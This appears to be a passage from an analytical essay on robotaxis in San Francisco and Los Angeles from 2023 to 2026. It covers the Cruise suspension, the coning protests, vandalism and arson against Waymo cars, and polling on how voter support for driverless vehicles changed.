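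The commission voted 3–1 on August 10 to approve the permits, with one commissioner absent. At the hearing, several blind people spoke in favor of the permits, while several wheelchair users opposed them because the cars could not carry them. Genevieve Shiroma voted against the permits because she wanted the companies to explain first why their cars kept interfering with emergency crews, though she did not oppose robotaxis themselves. Reynolds dismissed the fire department's reports as lacking rigor. He had been Cruise's top lawyer before he joined the commission, which gave opponents another reason to distrust the process.

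The next day, California Globe reported, ten Cruise cars stalled in the North Beach neighborhood and caused a traffic jam. A week after the vote, a Cruise car carrying a passenger collided with a fire truck. Hetzner (2023) reported that the passenger went to the hospital and that Cruise agreed to immediately take half its robotaxis off the city's streets, as the DMV had demanded. Within two weeks of the vote, the DMV had thus imposed the kind of fleet limit that the other state agency had declined to set.

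### The October crash and Cruise's suspension

On the night of October 2, a human driver hit a woman at Fifth and Market Streets, knocking her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, and fled. The robotaxi hit her and stopped. It then started moving again with her trapped underneath and dragged her about 20 feet.

On October 24 the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and public service, effective immediately. Autoblog's *California DMV yanks GM Cruise's license to operate without a backup driver* (2023) reported that the agency had found the cars unsafe for public operation and that it had also found the company had misrepresented safety information. According to KQED's *California DMV pumps the brakes on Cruise driverless taxis in San Francisco* (2023), Cruise had not disclosed the full details of the collision. Its public account had left out the dragging. Under the CPUC's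 rules, losing the DMV permit automatically suspended Cruise's paid driverless service. Before the end of the month, the company withdrew its driverless cars nationwide.

The suspension is good evidence that institutions could respond to a failure and that the public still had a way to refuse the service. A regulator removed one of the two operators three weeks after the crash and ten weeks after another regulator had approved its expansion. But this happened only after a serious injury, and regulators had depended on the company to tell them what its car had done. The city had made better disclosure rules a central demand, and Safe Street Rebel had called for unredacted company data, according to Slashdot's *Does 'Coning' Self-Driving Cars Protest Tech Industry Impacts?*. Both had warned mostly about stalled cars and did not predict this crash, but they had identified the weakness in disclosure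 that let Cruise hide part of it.

### What 325 public comments contained

Sina Nordhoff, a transport researcher at Delft University of Technology, studied the opposition in *Understanding and addressing the resistance towards autonomous vehicles (AVs)* (2023). Nordhoff analyzed 325 comments, totaling 2,283 sentences, that people sent to the CPUC between February 2020 and August 2023. Most of the writers seemed to have encountered the cars as bystanders, and only a few reported having ridden in one.

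Nordhoff read the comments to develop a list of themes and gave each theme a set of keywords. A program then counted the sentences that contained at least two keywords from the same set. The table lists the perceived threats that the program found at least once.

| Perceived threat | Sentences |
|---|---|
| Collisions, near misses and other dangerous encounters | 76 |
| No driver to make eye contact or exchange gestures with | 76 |
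| Congestion and blocked traffic, including emergency vehicles | 52 |
| Poor access for disabled people | 51 |
| Surveillance and data privacy | 42 |
| Unpredictable driving | 26 |
| Lack of public say in the decision | 25 |
| Energy use and pollution | 21 |
| Loss of drivers' jobs | 19 |
| Harm to public transit, walking and cycling | 17 |
| Unclear liability | 16 |

The counts are a rough guide at best. The program found no sentences about illegal driving or about companies withholding data, yet Nordhoff quotes several comments on each. It found one sentence saying the cars were good for safety, but the paper quotes eight such comments. One cyclist whom human drivers had hit several times felt much safer around robotaxis. Some keywords, such as "unsafe", also belong to several themes. Small differences between rows therefore mean little, and a zero doesn't mean that nobody raised the issue.

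The quotations are more informative. One person waited 20 minutes on a bus stuck behind a stopped robotaxi. Others said they normally make eye contact with the driver before stepping into a crosswalk, which is impossible when nobody is driving. These writers described specific problems from experience, but some relied on rumor. One had heard that the cars had killed "some small dogs", while the reported case was one dog, hit by a Waymo with a safety driver on board.

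Nordhoff argues that researchers should not treat resistance as an obstacle to remove, because it can express legitimate concerns about a change. The paper draws on studies of wind farms, which found that local resistance is low when burdens and benefits are shared fairly, residents can take part in decisions and people trust the developers. San Francisco's objectors complained about all three. Nordhoff's argument is persuasive for blocked buses and inaccessible cars, where the comments identified problems that the companies or the state could fix. But a legitimate concern can still be inaccurate, and the study did not check whether the comments were true.

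People who write to a regulator, like BikePGH's respondents, are not a random sample of a city. Some respond to campaigns, and later writers could read what earlier ones had posted. The method of collecting opinions also matters a great deal. Someone who read only the CPUC's formal file on Cruise would have thought almost everyone wanted the expansion, because it contained 39 responses in support, many from business groups and disability organizations, against one protest and two expressions of concern.

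### Was coning a failure to adapt?

There are reasons to criticize the cone protests. Members of Safe Street Rebel wanted fewer cars of every kind, so no safety record could have satisfied them. Their tactic also turned an empty moving car into the kind of obstacle they complained about, and an ambulance stuck behind it would be delayed just as long as if the car had stopped on its own. And they could not show that they spoke for the city. The activist interviewed by Disconnect claimed that most residents disliked the cars but offered no survey, while Taylor cited a report that more than 80,000 people were on Waymo's waiting list.

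But adaptation also includes finding faults and objecting to them. Safe Street Rebel drew attention to problems that the city's records confirm, and told people about a little-known decision while they could still comment on it. Its method did no damage, unlike the tire slashing in Chandler. In Creative Collaboration's *Protesters continue coning GM's Cruise, Waymo vehicles* (2023), the writer Brian Merchant compares the activists favorably to the Luddites, the English textile workers who fought factory machinery in the early 1800s. He argues that many Luddites worked with machines themselves and objected to a few people taking the benefits at everyone else's expense.

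Coning fits the second description better, though there is more evidence that it drew publicity than that it changed the rules. The CPUC had started revising its data requirements before the Week of Cone, and afterward it approved everything the companies had asked for. The DMV acted in response to crashes. The city agencies contributed more to adaptation than the activists did, by collecting most of the evidence and proposing specific limits, but their work drew far less attention.

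The campaign seems to have faded soon after the vote. Cruise told reporters that coning had fallen sharply since August 10 and had been "tied to that moment", Carlist reported, while a spokesman for the group said it was "definitely not over". Members were still going out at night in late August, but neither company would say how often its cars had been coned, so outsiders could not check the decline. If Cruise was right, the protest shrank because the decision had passed, not because people had grown used to the cars or changed their minds. The suspension in October then removed Cruise, the company responsible for most of the reported incidents. Safe Street Rebel kept recording the cars' mistakes, and its list had passed 500 by the end of December, according to Michigan Public (2023).

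## San Francisco and Los Angeles, 2024 to 2026: slashed tires and burned cars

Coning stopped cars without damaging them, but in the best-known attacks since the start of 2024, people in San Francisco and Los Angeles slashed the tires of Waymo's cars, stomped on their windshields and burned at least six of them. Most of the attackers never explained why.

### The Chinatown fire

On February 10, 2024, a crowd attacked a Waymo robotaxi in San Francisco's Chinatown during Lunar New Year celebrations. The attack began just before 9 p.m., and the car was empty, according to Popular Science's *A crowd torched a Waymo robotaxi in San Francisco*. An eyewitness quoted in Autobody News' *Waymo Driverless Robotaxi Attacked, Set on Fire in San Francisco* said the car was at the front of a small traffic holdup when someone jumped onto its hood. People then broke the windows, one of them with a skateboard,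 and threw a firework inside, starting a fire that destroyed the car. Firefighters heard that about ten people had taken part, while others cheered.

The attack came four months after the Cruise crash, so hostility to robotaxis is a plausible motive. But Mollman (2024), in *Videos show San Francisco crowd destroying Waymo robotaxi*, could not tell whether the crowd disliked robotaxis or the celebration had got out of hand. An excited crowd with fireworks and a car that couldn't leave are enough to explain the fire, though the crowd may also have resented robotaxis.

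The district attorney's office later charged a 14-year-old with vandalism, according to Techyes' *A 14-year-old is charged in fire that destroyed a driverless Waymo vehicle*. Police said the teenager had thrown the firework.

### Repeat attackers in San Francisco

In June 2024, one person apparently slashed the tires of 20 Waymo cars in less than 31 hours. The San Francisco Police Department's *SFPD Makes Arrest in Serial Vandalism Case Involving Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) lists 17 times and places, from 6:37 p.m. on June 24 to 1:19 a.m. on June 26. Officers arrested a 36-year-old woman on June 26 for three of the cars and added 17 counts on July 3. News reports often give the total as 17, but adding the three cars from the initial arrest gives 20, the number Waymo reported. Waymo told KQED that some of the cars had passengers aboard.

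Police also accused the woman of slashing the tires of seven other vehicles: her overdue rental car, the tow truck that came to collect it, and five cars with people inside. She seems to have chosen the Waymo cars deliberately, since there were twenty in a row, but the other seven vehicles suggest that her anger wasn't only about robotaxis. She pleaded not guilty. Her public defender said she needed help rather than jail, and accused the district attorney of punishing poor people on behalf of corporations. Neither he nor the police said why she chose Waymo.

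A second series of attacks led to charges in August 2025. According to KTVU's *Man charged for vandalism of Waymo cars in San Francisco*, prosecutors accused a 45-year-old man of four attacks in the South of Market neighborhood. On July 4 he allegedly dove onto a car's hood and put a traffic cone over its sensors. On July 29 he allegedly damaged two cars within half an hour. The San Francisco District Attorney (2025) alleged that on August 11 he yelled incoherently and stomped on a car's windshield until it caved in, while a passenger was inside. He was already on bail in other cases, including one over damage to a Waymo car.

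The use of a cone resembles the 2023 protests, but nothing in the charges suggests a political purpose. A personal grievance or a mental health crisis could explain either series of attacks. Two people account for 24 damaged cars, so the number of cars damaged is a poor measure of public opinion.

### The fires in downtown Los Angeles

Waymo's largest loss in a single evening came on June 8, 2025, during protests in Los Angeles against raids by Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). At about 5 p.m., demonstrators reached five Waymo cars lined up on Los Angeles Street. They slashed the tires, smashed the windows, painted anti-ICE slogans on the cars and started setting them on fire.

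Reports differ on how many cars burned. OODA Loop, repeating an early account from the Los Angeles Times, reported three, and Fortune (2025) reported at least four. CBS News' *Waymo suspends car service in downtown Los Angeles* (2025) described footage of the charred remains of five, while KFI AM 640's *Waymo Suspends Downtown LA Service After Self-Driving Cars Torched* (2025) reported smoke coming from "about six". Waymo gave two totals for cars damaged in any way, five in LAist's *Waymo is avoiding downtown LA after its taxis were vandalized* and at least six in Mathews (2025), *At least 6 Waymo autonomous vehicles have been vandalized amid anti-ICE protests*.

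Most likely, five cars burned and at least one more was damaged in some other way. The lower figures probably date from earlier in the evening, when fewer cars had caught fire.

No riders were hurt, and Waymo said that passengers had got out before the attacks. Firefighters at first let the cars burn because burning lithium-ion batteries release toxic gases, including hydrogen fluoride. Scientific American reported that the fires left little of each car except wheel rims and traces of aluminum. Analysts estimated that each car cost $150,000 to $200,000, so the loss from five cars would be $750,000 to $1 million.

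### Were the cars singled out?

Waymo told CBS, "We do not believe our vehicles were intentionally targeted," and said they had happened to be present during the protests. KFI AM 640 reported that someone had summoned the cars to the street, which would suggest a plan. But 404 Media's *Waymo Pauses Service in Downtown LA Neighborhood* (2025) reported that nobody knew whether protesters had called the cars, ridden in them or found them passing through.

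Even if Waymo is right about how the cars got there, the attackers may still have chosen them over other things within reach. Testing this would require a count of the ordinary cars on the same streets that escaped damage, and none seems to exist. People also damaged electric scooters, looted shops and set a highway patrol vehicle on fire. The slogans reporters quoted from the Waymo cars were about ICE, not self-driving technology.

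Many commentators nevertheless thought the cars symbolized surveillance, which people in San Francisco had already complained about in 2023. In April 2025, 404 Media had reported that Los Angeles police obtained footage from a Waymo car while looking for a hit-and-run driver. Some protesters reportedly called the cars "spy cars", according to The New Republic's *The Symbolic Power of Burning Waymo Robotaxis*. A member of Safe Street Rebel, the group behind coning, called them "drones on the ground" in Gazetteer SF's *The robotaxis are scared*.

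The concern has a factual basis, since police had used robotaxi footage, but in the known case they were investigating a driver who hit a pedestrian, not looking for immigrants. People protesting against a federal agency could still reasonably worry about what footage authorities might later seek with a warrant.

Others emphasized resentment of technology companies. Adam Millard-Ball, who directs the Institute of Transportation Studies at the University of California, Los Angeles, argued in NBC News' *Why Waymo cars became sitting ducks during the L.A. protests* that people attack robotaxis as symbols of inequality and corporate power, not because the cars drive themselves. He noted that people sometimes target electric scooters too. This supports his explanation over anger about surveillance, since scooters don't film the whole street. *Why Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Became a Target of Protesters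 in Los Angeles* (de Guzman and Sutherland, 2025) quotes labor organizer Elise Joshi, who complained more specifically that politicians were using Waymo as an excuse to cut funding for public transit.

The cars were also convenient targets. A robotaxi won't drive through people standing around it, and it has no driver to plead with the crowd or get hurt. Burning one blocks a street, which de Guzman and Sutherland report was part of the purpose. The lack of a driver may also make burning one easier to justify. Racial justice organizer Samuel Sinyangwe mocked people who called burning "a robot car" violent when police were shooting protesters with rubber bullets.

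These explanations can all be partly true. Anger about the raids explains why people were destroying property that evening, and convenience helps explain why they destroyed robotaxis. The evidence that surveillance or corporate power was a motive is weaker. People rarely volunteer reasons for their crimes, as The New Republic observed, and this evidence comes almost entirely from activists and commentators who did not say they had taken part.

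### Attacks in 2026

Attacks continued in 2026, though the two best-documented cases were much smaller. Late one night in May, two people attacked a Waymo car in San Francisco's Marina district and shattered its windshield while a rider, Sherman Watson, was in the front passenger seat. Watson was trapped for about ten minutes, unable to sound the horn or get customer service to move the car, and thought his life was in danger (Barmann 2026, *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle*).

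On July 11, Los Angeles police arrested a man after an attack on a Waymo car in East Hollywood at about 1:35 p.m. A bystander filmed it, according to MyNewsLA's *LAPD Arrests Alleged Vandal of Hollywood Waymo* (2026). The motive in both cases is unknown.

Not every burned Waymo was attacked. Maxwell (2026) reported in *Passenger Films Waymo Driving Through Lit Firework, Another Empty Robotaxi Catches Fire* that an empty Waymo caught fire in San Francisco on July 4, 2026, after driving through a lit firework. Someone had set off the firework illegally, but the car drove into it. A count of attacks based on pictures of burned cars would wrongly include this one, because the wreck would look much like the one in Chinatown.

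### What attacks can show about public opinion

After the Los Angeles fires, another Safe Street Rebel organizer told Gazetteer SF it was "very clear" that there was significant opposition to Waymo, but the attacks can't establish that. About ten people took part in the Chinatown fire, in a city of more than 800,000, and they could have burned the car even if everyone else in San Francisco had approved of robotaxis. The cheering shows that the attackers had some sympathizers, but a late-evening festival crowd isn't a representative sample of the city.

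A lack of attacks would be equally poor evidence of approval, because most people who dislike a company don't destroy its property, and some who want to are afraid of arrest. The attacks do show that a few people were hostile or reckless enough to endanger riders, and that one person could disable a car.

Counts of attacks over time are also misleading unless they are adjusted for the number of cars. Fortune (2023) put Waymo's San Francisco fleet at around 200. By mid-2025 the company had more than 1,500 cars across four metropolitan areas, and in June 2026 it recalled nearly 4,000, according to *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones* (Miller, 2026). The last two figures imply that the fleet grew to about 2.6 times its size in a year. If each car were still as likely to be attacked, ten attacks a year would become about 26 without anyone growing more hostile.

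A rate corrects for this. Two versions would be useful:

- Attacks per million miles = number of attacks ÷ (miles driven ÷ 1,000,000)
- Attacks per 1,000 cars per year = (number of attacks in the year ÷ average fleet) × 1,000

If a company recorded 10 attacks in 20 million miles one year and 15 in 40 million the next, the number of attacks would have risen by half, but the rate would have fallen from 0.5 to 0.375 per million miles.

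Rough mileage and trip totals are available for calculating incident rates. Waymo already publishes crash rates per million miles, such as 0.05 airbag deployments in its cars, compared with a benchmark of 1.06 for human drivers. For California, Robotaxi Tracker's *CPUC Quarterly Reports* shows 3.9 million trip requests in the last quarter of 2025, of which Waymo fulfilled 95.5%, or about 3.7 million. It also gives rates of collisions and complaints per 100,000 trips.

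There is no reliable count of attacks. The CPUC's *AV Program Quarterly Reporting* requires larger services to report each time a car stops when it should be moving. An attack might be recorded as one of these stoppages, but neither the state nor Waymo seems to publish a separate total for attacks. Police records may not provide one either. After the Los Angeles fires, a police spokesperson told LAist that the department had no information about the cars and had seen them burning on television.

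Even the best-known attacks in the two cities show that news reports can't replace an official count. In the table, a series of attacks by one person counts as one episode, and so does a crowd's attack on a single evening.

| Period | Cars attacked | Separate episodes |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 21 | 2 |
| 2025 | 12 | 4 |
| January to July 2026 | 2 | 2 |

The 2025 row includes a car torn apart in Los Angeles in January and one vandalized in San Francisco during the June protests. It uses Waymo's higher figure of six for Los Angeles. Between 2024 and 2025, the number of cars attacked fell by more than 40%, while the number of episodes doubled. One woman's actions over two days account for nearly all of the 2024 total. The figures for 2026 are even less reliable, because reporters may have stopped treating a smashed windshield as news. Dividing these incomplete counts by the fleet size would give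 a rate that looks precise but can't establish whether attacks per car became more or less common.

The New Republic put Waymo's Los Angeles fleet at 300 cars, so the fires destroyed about 1.7% of it in a single evening. That evening was too unusual to use as a measure of the normal risk to a car.

Even a complete record of attacks would be hard to interpret, because the rate per mile depends partly on where the cars drive. A car that passes a protest faces a very different risk from one that drives the same distance through quiet suburbs. A company can also lower its rate by keeping its cars away from angry crowds, even if public opinion of them stays the same.

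### How the police and Waymo responded

Prosecutors have had more success against individuals than against crowds. San Francisco charged the two alleged repeat attackers and the teenager from Chinatown. In Los Angeles, nobody had been arrested for the fires by the end of that week, when the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives took over the investigation. The U.S. Attorney's Office (2026) later announced six guilty pleas for violence on the evening of the fires, but they were for attacks on highway patrol officers at a nearby overpass. No charges over the burned Waymo cars appear to have been made public.

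Waymo's quickest response was to withdraw its cars. It stopped serving downtown Los Angeles and avoided several parts of San Francisco, including the area around City Hall and parts of the Mission District, a historically Latino neighborhood. This protected riders and property, but it also took the service away from people who had no part in the attacks. NBC News found that the app still refused trips to parts of the Mission days after the main protest there, even on quiet mornings, while Uber and Lyft kept serving the neighborhood. Some people online called this "redlining", after the old practice of denying home loans in mostly Black areas. Waymo said the restrictions were temporary and precautionary, but it published no map of them, so outsiders couldn't easily check whether the restrictions matched the danger.

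The company had no comparable answer for a rider caught in an attack. NBC News reported in June 2025 that robotaxi companies seemed largely at a loss over how to deter vandalism in the long term, and Waymo declined an interview on the subject. UCLA IoES's *Rajit Gadh for the The San Francisco Standard* mentions possible additions such as temperature and odor sensors and cooling mechanisms. These might help a car detect or withstand a fire, but they wouldn't help a passenger escape someone breaking the windshield.

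Watson's ten-minute incident in the Marina happened almost two years after the tire slashings showed that people would attack occupied cars. This counts against the claim that companies adapt after a failure, although the problem is hard. A car that drove at attackers to escape could kill a bystander, so Waymo has good reason not to build one. Better emergency support for riders would not create that risk.

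Sharing footage with police is the response to the attacks most closely tied to the complaint about surveillance. Each car has 29 cameras, and Waymo has helped police identify vandals. The company says it gives information to law enforcement only after a valid legal request, usually a warrant, subpoena or court order, and that it narrows or contests overly broad requests. Those limits offer passersby some protection, but protesters have to trust the company and the courts to apply them. Attacks also give police new reasons to request video, so burning a car to protest surveillance may lead to more surveillance.

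Watson found that the same policy could work against a victim. He asked Waymo for video of the attack, and the company refused because he had no proper legal basis for the request. Police had classified the incident as "malicious mischief". Barmann reports that police couldn't seek a warrant for the footage unless Waymo, as the owner of the damaged car, wanted to press charges.

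## How San Francisco voters came to support robotaxis

Two polls give a better picture of what most San Franciscans thought than the attacks, which involved too few people. GrowSF, a local political group that endorses candidates and publishes voter guides, had the polling firm FM3 ask voters whether they supported or opposed letting "fully autonomous, driverless vehicles" carry passengers on the city's roads. In September 2023, 44% supported this and 51% opposed it. By July 2025, 67% supported it and 29% opposed it.

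GrowSF's *Autonomous Vehicle Support* (2025) also shows how strongly people felt.

| Answer | September 2023 | July 2025 | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly support | 19% | 38% | +19 |
| Somewhat support | 25% | 29% | +4 |
| Neither | 6% | 4% | −2 |
| Somewhat oppose | 16% | 13% | −3 |
| Strongly oppose | 35% | 16% | −19 |

Net support, the percentage in favor minus the percentage opposed, rose 45 points in 22 months, from −7 (44 − 51) to +38 (67 − 29).

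### Could the rise be a polling error?

Random sampling can't explain a change this large. The published margins of error, 4.9 points in 2023 and 3.5 points in 2025, apply to single percentages, and net support is less certain than that. Its standard error, the typical size of the error that comes from questioning a sample instead of everyone, is:

√[(s + o − (s − o)²) ÷ n]

Here *s* is the share who support the cars, *o* the share who oppose them and *n* the number of people polled. The standard error is about 4.5 points for the 2023 poll of 458 voters and 3.2 points for the 2025 poll of 802. The standard error of the change between the polls is √(4.5² + 3.2²), or about 5.5 points. The 45-point rise is about eight times that, and the true rise was probably between 34 and 56 points.

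The size of the second sample is unclear. GrowSF's *San Francisco's Vibes* (2025) lists only 455 interviews for a poll on the same dates, but GrowSF asked 539 robotaxi supporters a follow-up question. That is 67% of 802, so 802 appears to be the right sample size for this question. With 455 interviews, the margin of error on the change would be about 12 points instead of 11.

A more serious concern is that GrowSF, which sponsored the polls, campaigns for robotaxis. GrowSF's *Everybody loves Waymo* (2025) announced the later result and included a tool for emailing the city's Board of Supervisors. Still, the poll question is neutral, and a bias in both polls would distort the level of support more than the change in support between them. The first result also went against GrowSF's position.

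GrowSF could still choose which results to publish. Its *September 2023 Poll Results* (2023) covers topics from bike lanes to algebra classes but leaves out the robotaxi question. GrowSF might not have publicized a fall in support as eagerly as it did the rise. Both polls also covered voters rather than all residents, and FM3 interviewed them only in English and Chinese, so it probably missed some Spanish speakers.

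No other pollster appears to have asked San Franciscans the same question in both years. The closest poll from 2023 was about heavy trucks. In August of that year, the Teamsters' *California Voters AB316 Survey Summary Memo* (2023) reported that 73% of California voters wanted a human safety operator in self-driving vehicles weighing over 10,000 pounds. The Teamsters represent truck drivers and were supporting a bill to require this. Both the subject and the sponsor could have affected the result, so it is poor evidence of opposition to robotaxis.

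### The Chronicle's poll in 2026

In spring 2026, the San Francisco Chronicle ran a more independent poll of 1,077 registered voters. Its article, republished by the trade magazine Mass Transit, reported that 42% considered self-driving cars "a good thing," 18% reacted negatively, 39% had mixed feelings, and 2% weren't sure.

Opinion divided along political lines. Among self-described progressives, 25% were favorable, 30% were negative and 43% were conflicted. Among moderates, 54% were favorable, 10% were negative and 35% were conflicted. People over 65 were slightly less open to the cars than younger people, and men and college graduates were somewhat more favorable than women and people without degrees.

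GrowSF's 67% and the Chronicle's 42% come from different questions, so they don't show that support fell by 25 points. GrowSF measured political acceptance by asking whether the city should allow the cars, and it offered no middle answer. The Chronicle measured attitudes by asking what people thought of the cars, and it let them say their feelings were mixed. A voter who likes how carefully the cars drive but worries about taxi drivers' jobs might answer "somewhat support" to GrowSF and "mixed" to the Chronicle without changing their mind.

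If everyone who called the cars a good thing would also allow them, and nobody with a negative view would, support on GrowSF's question could be anywhere from 42% to 81%, depending on how many of the conflicted voters would allow them. Conflicted voters made up 39% of the total, and support would be 67% if those willing to allow the cars accounted for 25 of those 39 points. The Chronicle's poll is therefore consistent with a rise, a fall or no change in support since 2025. It does show, independently of GrowSF, that voters who liked the cars outnumbered those who disliked them by more than two to one.

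Jeffrey Tumlin, the city's former transportation chief, counted himself among those with mixed views. He told the Chronicle that people tend to approve cautiously of a technology with clear advantages, such as obeying the speed limit, and clear drawbacks, such as adding to congestion and parking in bike lanes. Readers who wrote in for Axios' *What San Francisco readers really think about Waymo* (2026) raised similar doubts about how the cars drive and also worried about privacy and jobs. Because these readers chose to write in, their responses can't show how common those concerns are.

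### Five explanations for the change

Between the two GrowSF polls, at least five things happened in San Francisco that could have raised support for robotaxis. The table shows what we would expect if each were the main cause.

| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| People got used to the cars | Support rises as the cars become common, and strong feelings give way to indifference |
| The cars proved safe | Opinion follows the crash record, and supporters know something about it |
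| Cruise left | Most of the rise comes soon after October 2023, while opinion of Waymo itself changes less |
| More people became riders | The rise is largest among people who have ridden, and comes mostly after Waymo opened to everyone in June 2024 |
| Voters became happier with the city | Support rises along with the general mood, mostly in 2025 |

Several of these predictions are about timing, which two polls 22 months apart can't show. The other evidence still makes some explanations more likely than others.

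### Familiarity

San Franciscans were already used to robotaxis in September 2023, but a majority of voters opposed them. The public had been riding in driverless Cruise cars for 19 months, and hundreds of robotaxis were on the streets. That August, an audience booed when the host of a Patti Smith concert thanked Waymo for its sponsorship (The Japan Times, 2023). This opposition is hard to reconcile with GrowSF's explanation for the later support, which lists familiarity first and concludes that people are cautious about new technology but "quickly change their minds as they get used to it".

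The strength of people's answers also counts against habituation. Strong support doubled, while the two "somewhat" answers together barely moved, from 41% to 42%. If voters had simply stopped noticing the cars, we would expect more of these lukewarm answers. Some people may have moved from strong to mild opposition while others moved from mild to strong support, which would leave the middle the same size. But habituation alone can't explain the rise in strong support, so many voters must have come to like the cars.

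### Waymo's safety record

The best independent evidence on safety came out a year after the second poll. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers in San Francisco, Phoenix, Los Angeles and Austin from 2021 to 2024. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by car insurers, supported the study.

Crash counts for robotaxis and human drivers are hard to compare because robotaxi companies had to report even trivial contact to the federal government, while human drivers often don't report crashes to anyone. The researchers read the companies' crash descriptions and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. They started with 736 crashes involving self-driving cars from all companies and kept 159, including the doubtful cases. They then compared Waymo's driverless crashes per mile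 with police-reported crashes per mile for human drivers in the same regions, leaving out freeways.

Waymo's rate was 68% lower than the human rate across the four cities, but only 35% lower in San Francisco.

| San Francisco | Waymo crashes | Waymo miles | Waymo crashes per million miles | Human crashes per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 6 | 2.46 million | 2.44 | 2.72 |
| 2024 | 19 | 13.5 million | 1.41 | 2.03 |
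| 2022–2024 | 25 | 16.03 million | 1.56 | 2.40 |

The overall gap in San Francisco is unlikely to be due to chance, since 25 crashes over that distance are consistent with a true rate of about 1.0 to 2.3 per million miles. The comparison is still rough, because the judgments about police reports were subjective and the figures for human drivers include Oakland and other surrounding areas. Waymo's injury crashes in San Francisco were about a quarter as frequent as human drivers', but across the four cities nearly half the Waymo cars in the crashes were empty, so fewer people could be hurt.

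Waymo's cars may not have become any safer in the city from 2023 to 2024, so improved safety may not explain why people changed their minds. The company's crash rate there fell by 42%, but six crashes are too few to establish a trend because they are consistent with any true rate from about 0.9 to 5.3 per million miles.

People could still have had good reason to become more confident, because a good record over 13.5 million miles is much stronger evidence than one over 2.46 million. Although they could not have read the institute's study, they could have seen Waymo's own figures. When it opened the service to everyone, Waymo (2024) wrote that its cars had been in 17 fewer injury crashes over 3.8 million miles in San Francisco than human drivers would have been. GrowSF publicized newer Waymo results in May 2025, two months before its poll.

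Supporters' answers fit this explanation and suggest that some of them had learned from how the cars performed. When GrowSF asked the 539 supporters for their reasons, the most common answer, at 30%, was that the cars were safer than human drivers. Another 18% called the service dependable or efficient, 16% said it was safer than ride-shares, 12% called it the way of the future and 9% mentioned convenience.

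But people may approve of robotaxis first and find reasons afterward. Someone who likes not having to talk to a driver may say "safety" because it sounds like a better reason for a public policy. "Safer than ride-shares" may also mean that a passenger feels safer without a stranger in the car, not that crashes are less likely. GrowSF published no reasons for 2023, when supporters might have given the same ones. The 30% amounts to about a fifth of all voters polled, and some of them probably supported robotaxis all along.

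Crash rates also don't measure how often cars stop and block the road, which was one of the main complaints in 2023. In July 2026, dozens of Waymo cars became stranded in traffic after the city's Fourth of July fireworks. Axios (2026) reported that Mayor Daniel Lurie then asked the state to set tougher standards before letting companies expand further. The institute published its favorable study the same month.

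### Cruise's departure

Cruise withdrew its driverless cars within weeks of the first GrowSF poll, after one of them dragged a pedestrian and California suspended its permits. The crash happened on October 2, after the mid-September poll, so it can't explain why support started low. But voters already had reasons to be angry. A columnist in 48 Hills (2023), who admitted to having no polling data, wrote that people all over the city were furious, specifically about Cruise's cars.

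The insurance institute's study helps to show how much robotaxi crashes in San Francisco fell after Cruise left. Teoh and colleagues counted 32 driverless Cruise crashes in the city that were serious enough to report to the police. At most three happened before 2023, so at least 29 happened in the first ten months of that year, compared with six Waymo crashes in all of 2023. The two companies' combined total fell from at least 35 in 2023 to 19 in 2024, even though Waymo drove more than five times as far. Cruise didn't publish enough mileage data for a fair comparison of the two companies' crash rates, but residents saw fewer robotaxi crashes either way.

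Cruise's departure also matters because GrowSF asked about driverless vehicles in general. A voter who liked Waymo and hated Cruise might have said no in 2023 and yes in 2025 without changing their opinion of either company. Part of the 45-point rise may also be a recovery from an unusually bad summer. The first poll came only weeks after the North Beach traffic jam and the collision with a fire truck, and another robotaxi had got stuck in wet cement. No earlier poll exists to check this.

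The departure probably can't explain everything, because removing an annoyance doesn't obviously turn people into strong supporters of what remains.

### More riders

Riders might well become strong supporters, and their number grew sharply. In August 2023, Waymo (2023) reported only that "thousands" of San Franciscans had used its driverless service since late 2022. The company opened the service to everyone in June 2024, and its ridership rose by nearly 500% over the 19 months to January 2026, according to Piedmont Exedra's *Autonomous car use in California surges 500% since 2024* (2026).

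Support rose by 23 points. For riding alone to explain that, at least 23% of the city's voters would need to have taken a ride and switched from opposition or no opinion to support. If people who already supported the cars were more likely to ride, the share of voters who had ridden would have to be even higher. That may be possible in a city with so many rides, but GrowSF didn't publish separate results for riders and non-riders. Some of the increase probably came from bystanders or people who only read about the cars.

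### The mood of the city

San Franciscans also became happier with their city in these two years, which may have made them view robotaxis more favorably. In September 2023, 68% of voters thought San Francisco was on the wrong track, according to GrowSF (2023). By July 2025, more than half thought it was on the right track, up from 36% that February. In the San Francisco Chamber of Commerce's *CityBeat 2026 Poll Results presented by United Airlines* (2026), 64% of voters said the city was going in the right direction, up from 26% in 2021.

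San Francisco also had a new mayor, Lurie, who supported robotaxis, as the City of San Francisco's *Mayor Lurie welcomes autonomous vehicles to Market Street* shows. Axios (2025) reported that 73% of voters approved of him in July 2025, while only 28% had approved of his predecessor, London Breed, a year earlier. A popular mayor who treats robotaxis as part of downtown's recovery could persuade people who had never paid them much attention. Progressives were the least likely to approve of Lurie and, in the Chronicle's poll, the most skeptical of self-driving cars.

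But voters had not become happier with everything. In July 2025, 56% had an unfavorable opinion of the Board of Supervisors and 82% of Elon Musk, whose company Tesla was developing its own robotaxis. Voters' good mood probably increased support for robotaxis without being enough to make them popular.

A change in who votes can't have contributed much to the rise in support. In the Chronicle's poll, net favorability (favorable answers minus negative ones) was −5 among progressives and +44 among moderates, a gap of 49 points. If moderates had replaced progressives in a tenth of the electorate between 2023 and 2025, the citywide figure would have risen by about five points. The actual rise was nine times as large, so most of it must have come from people changing their minds.

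This evidence suggests that voters came to support robotaxis mainly because Cruise left and Waymo provided two years of mostly good service, with some help from the city's recovery. Familiarity alone is the weakest explanation. These conclusions are tentative because the changes happened in the same city at the same time, and nobody has separated their effects.

### What a comparison city would add

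As in Pittsburgh, we would need a comparison with people who live without the cars, here a similar city where pollsters asked the same question in 2023 and 2025. We could then subtract one change from the other:

Effect = (San Francisco in 2025 − San Francisco in 2023) − (comparison city in 2025 − comparison city in 2023)

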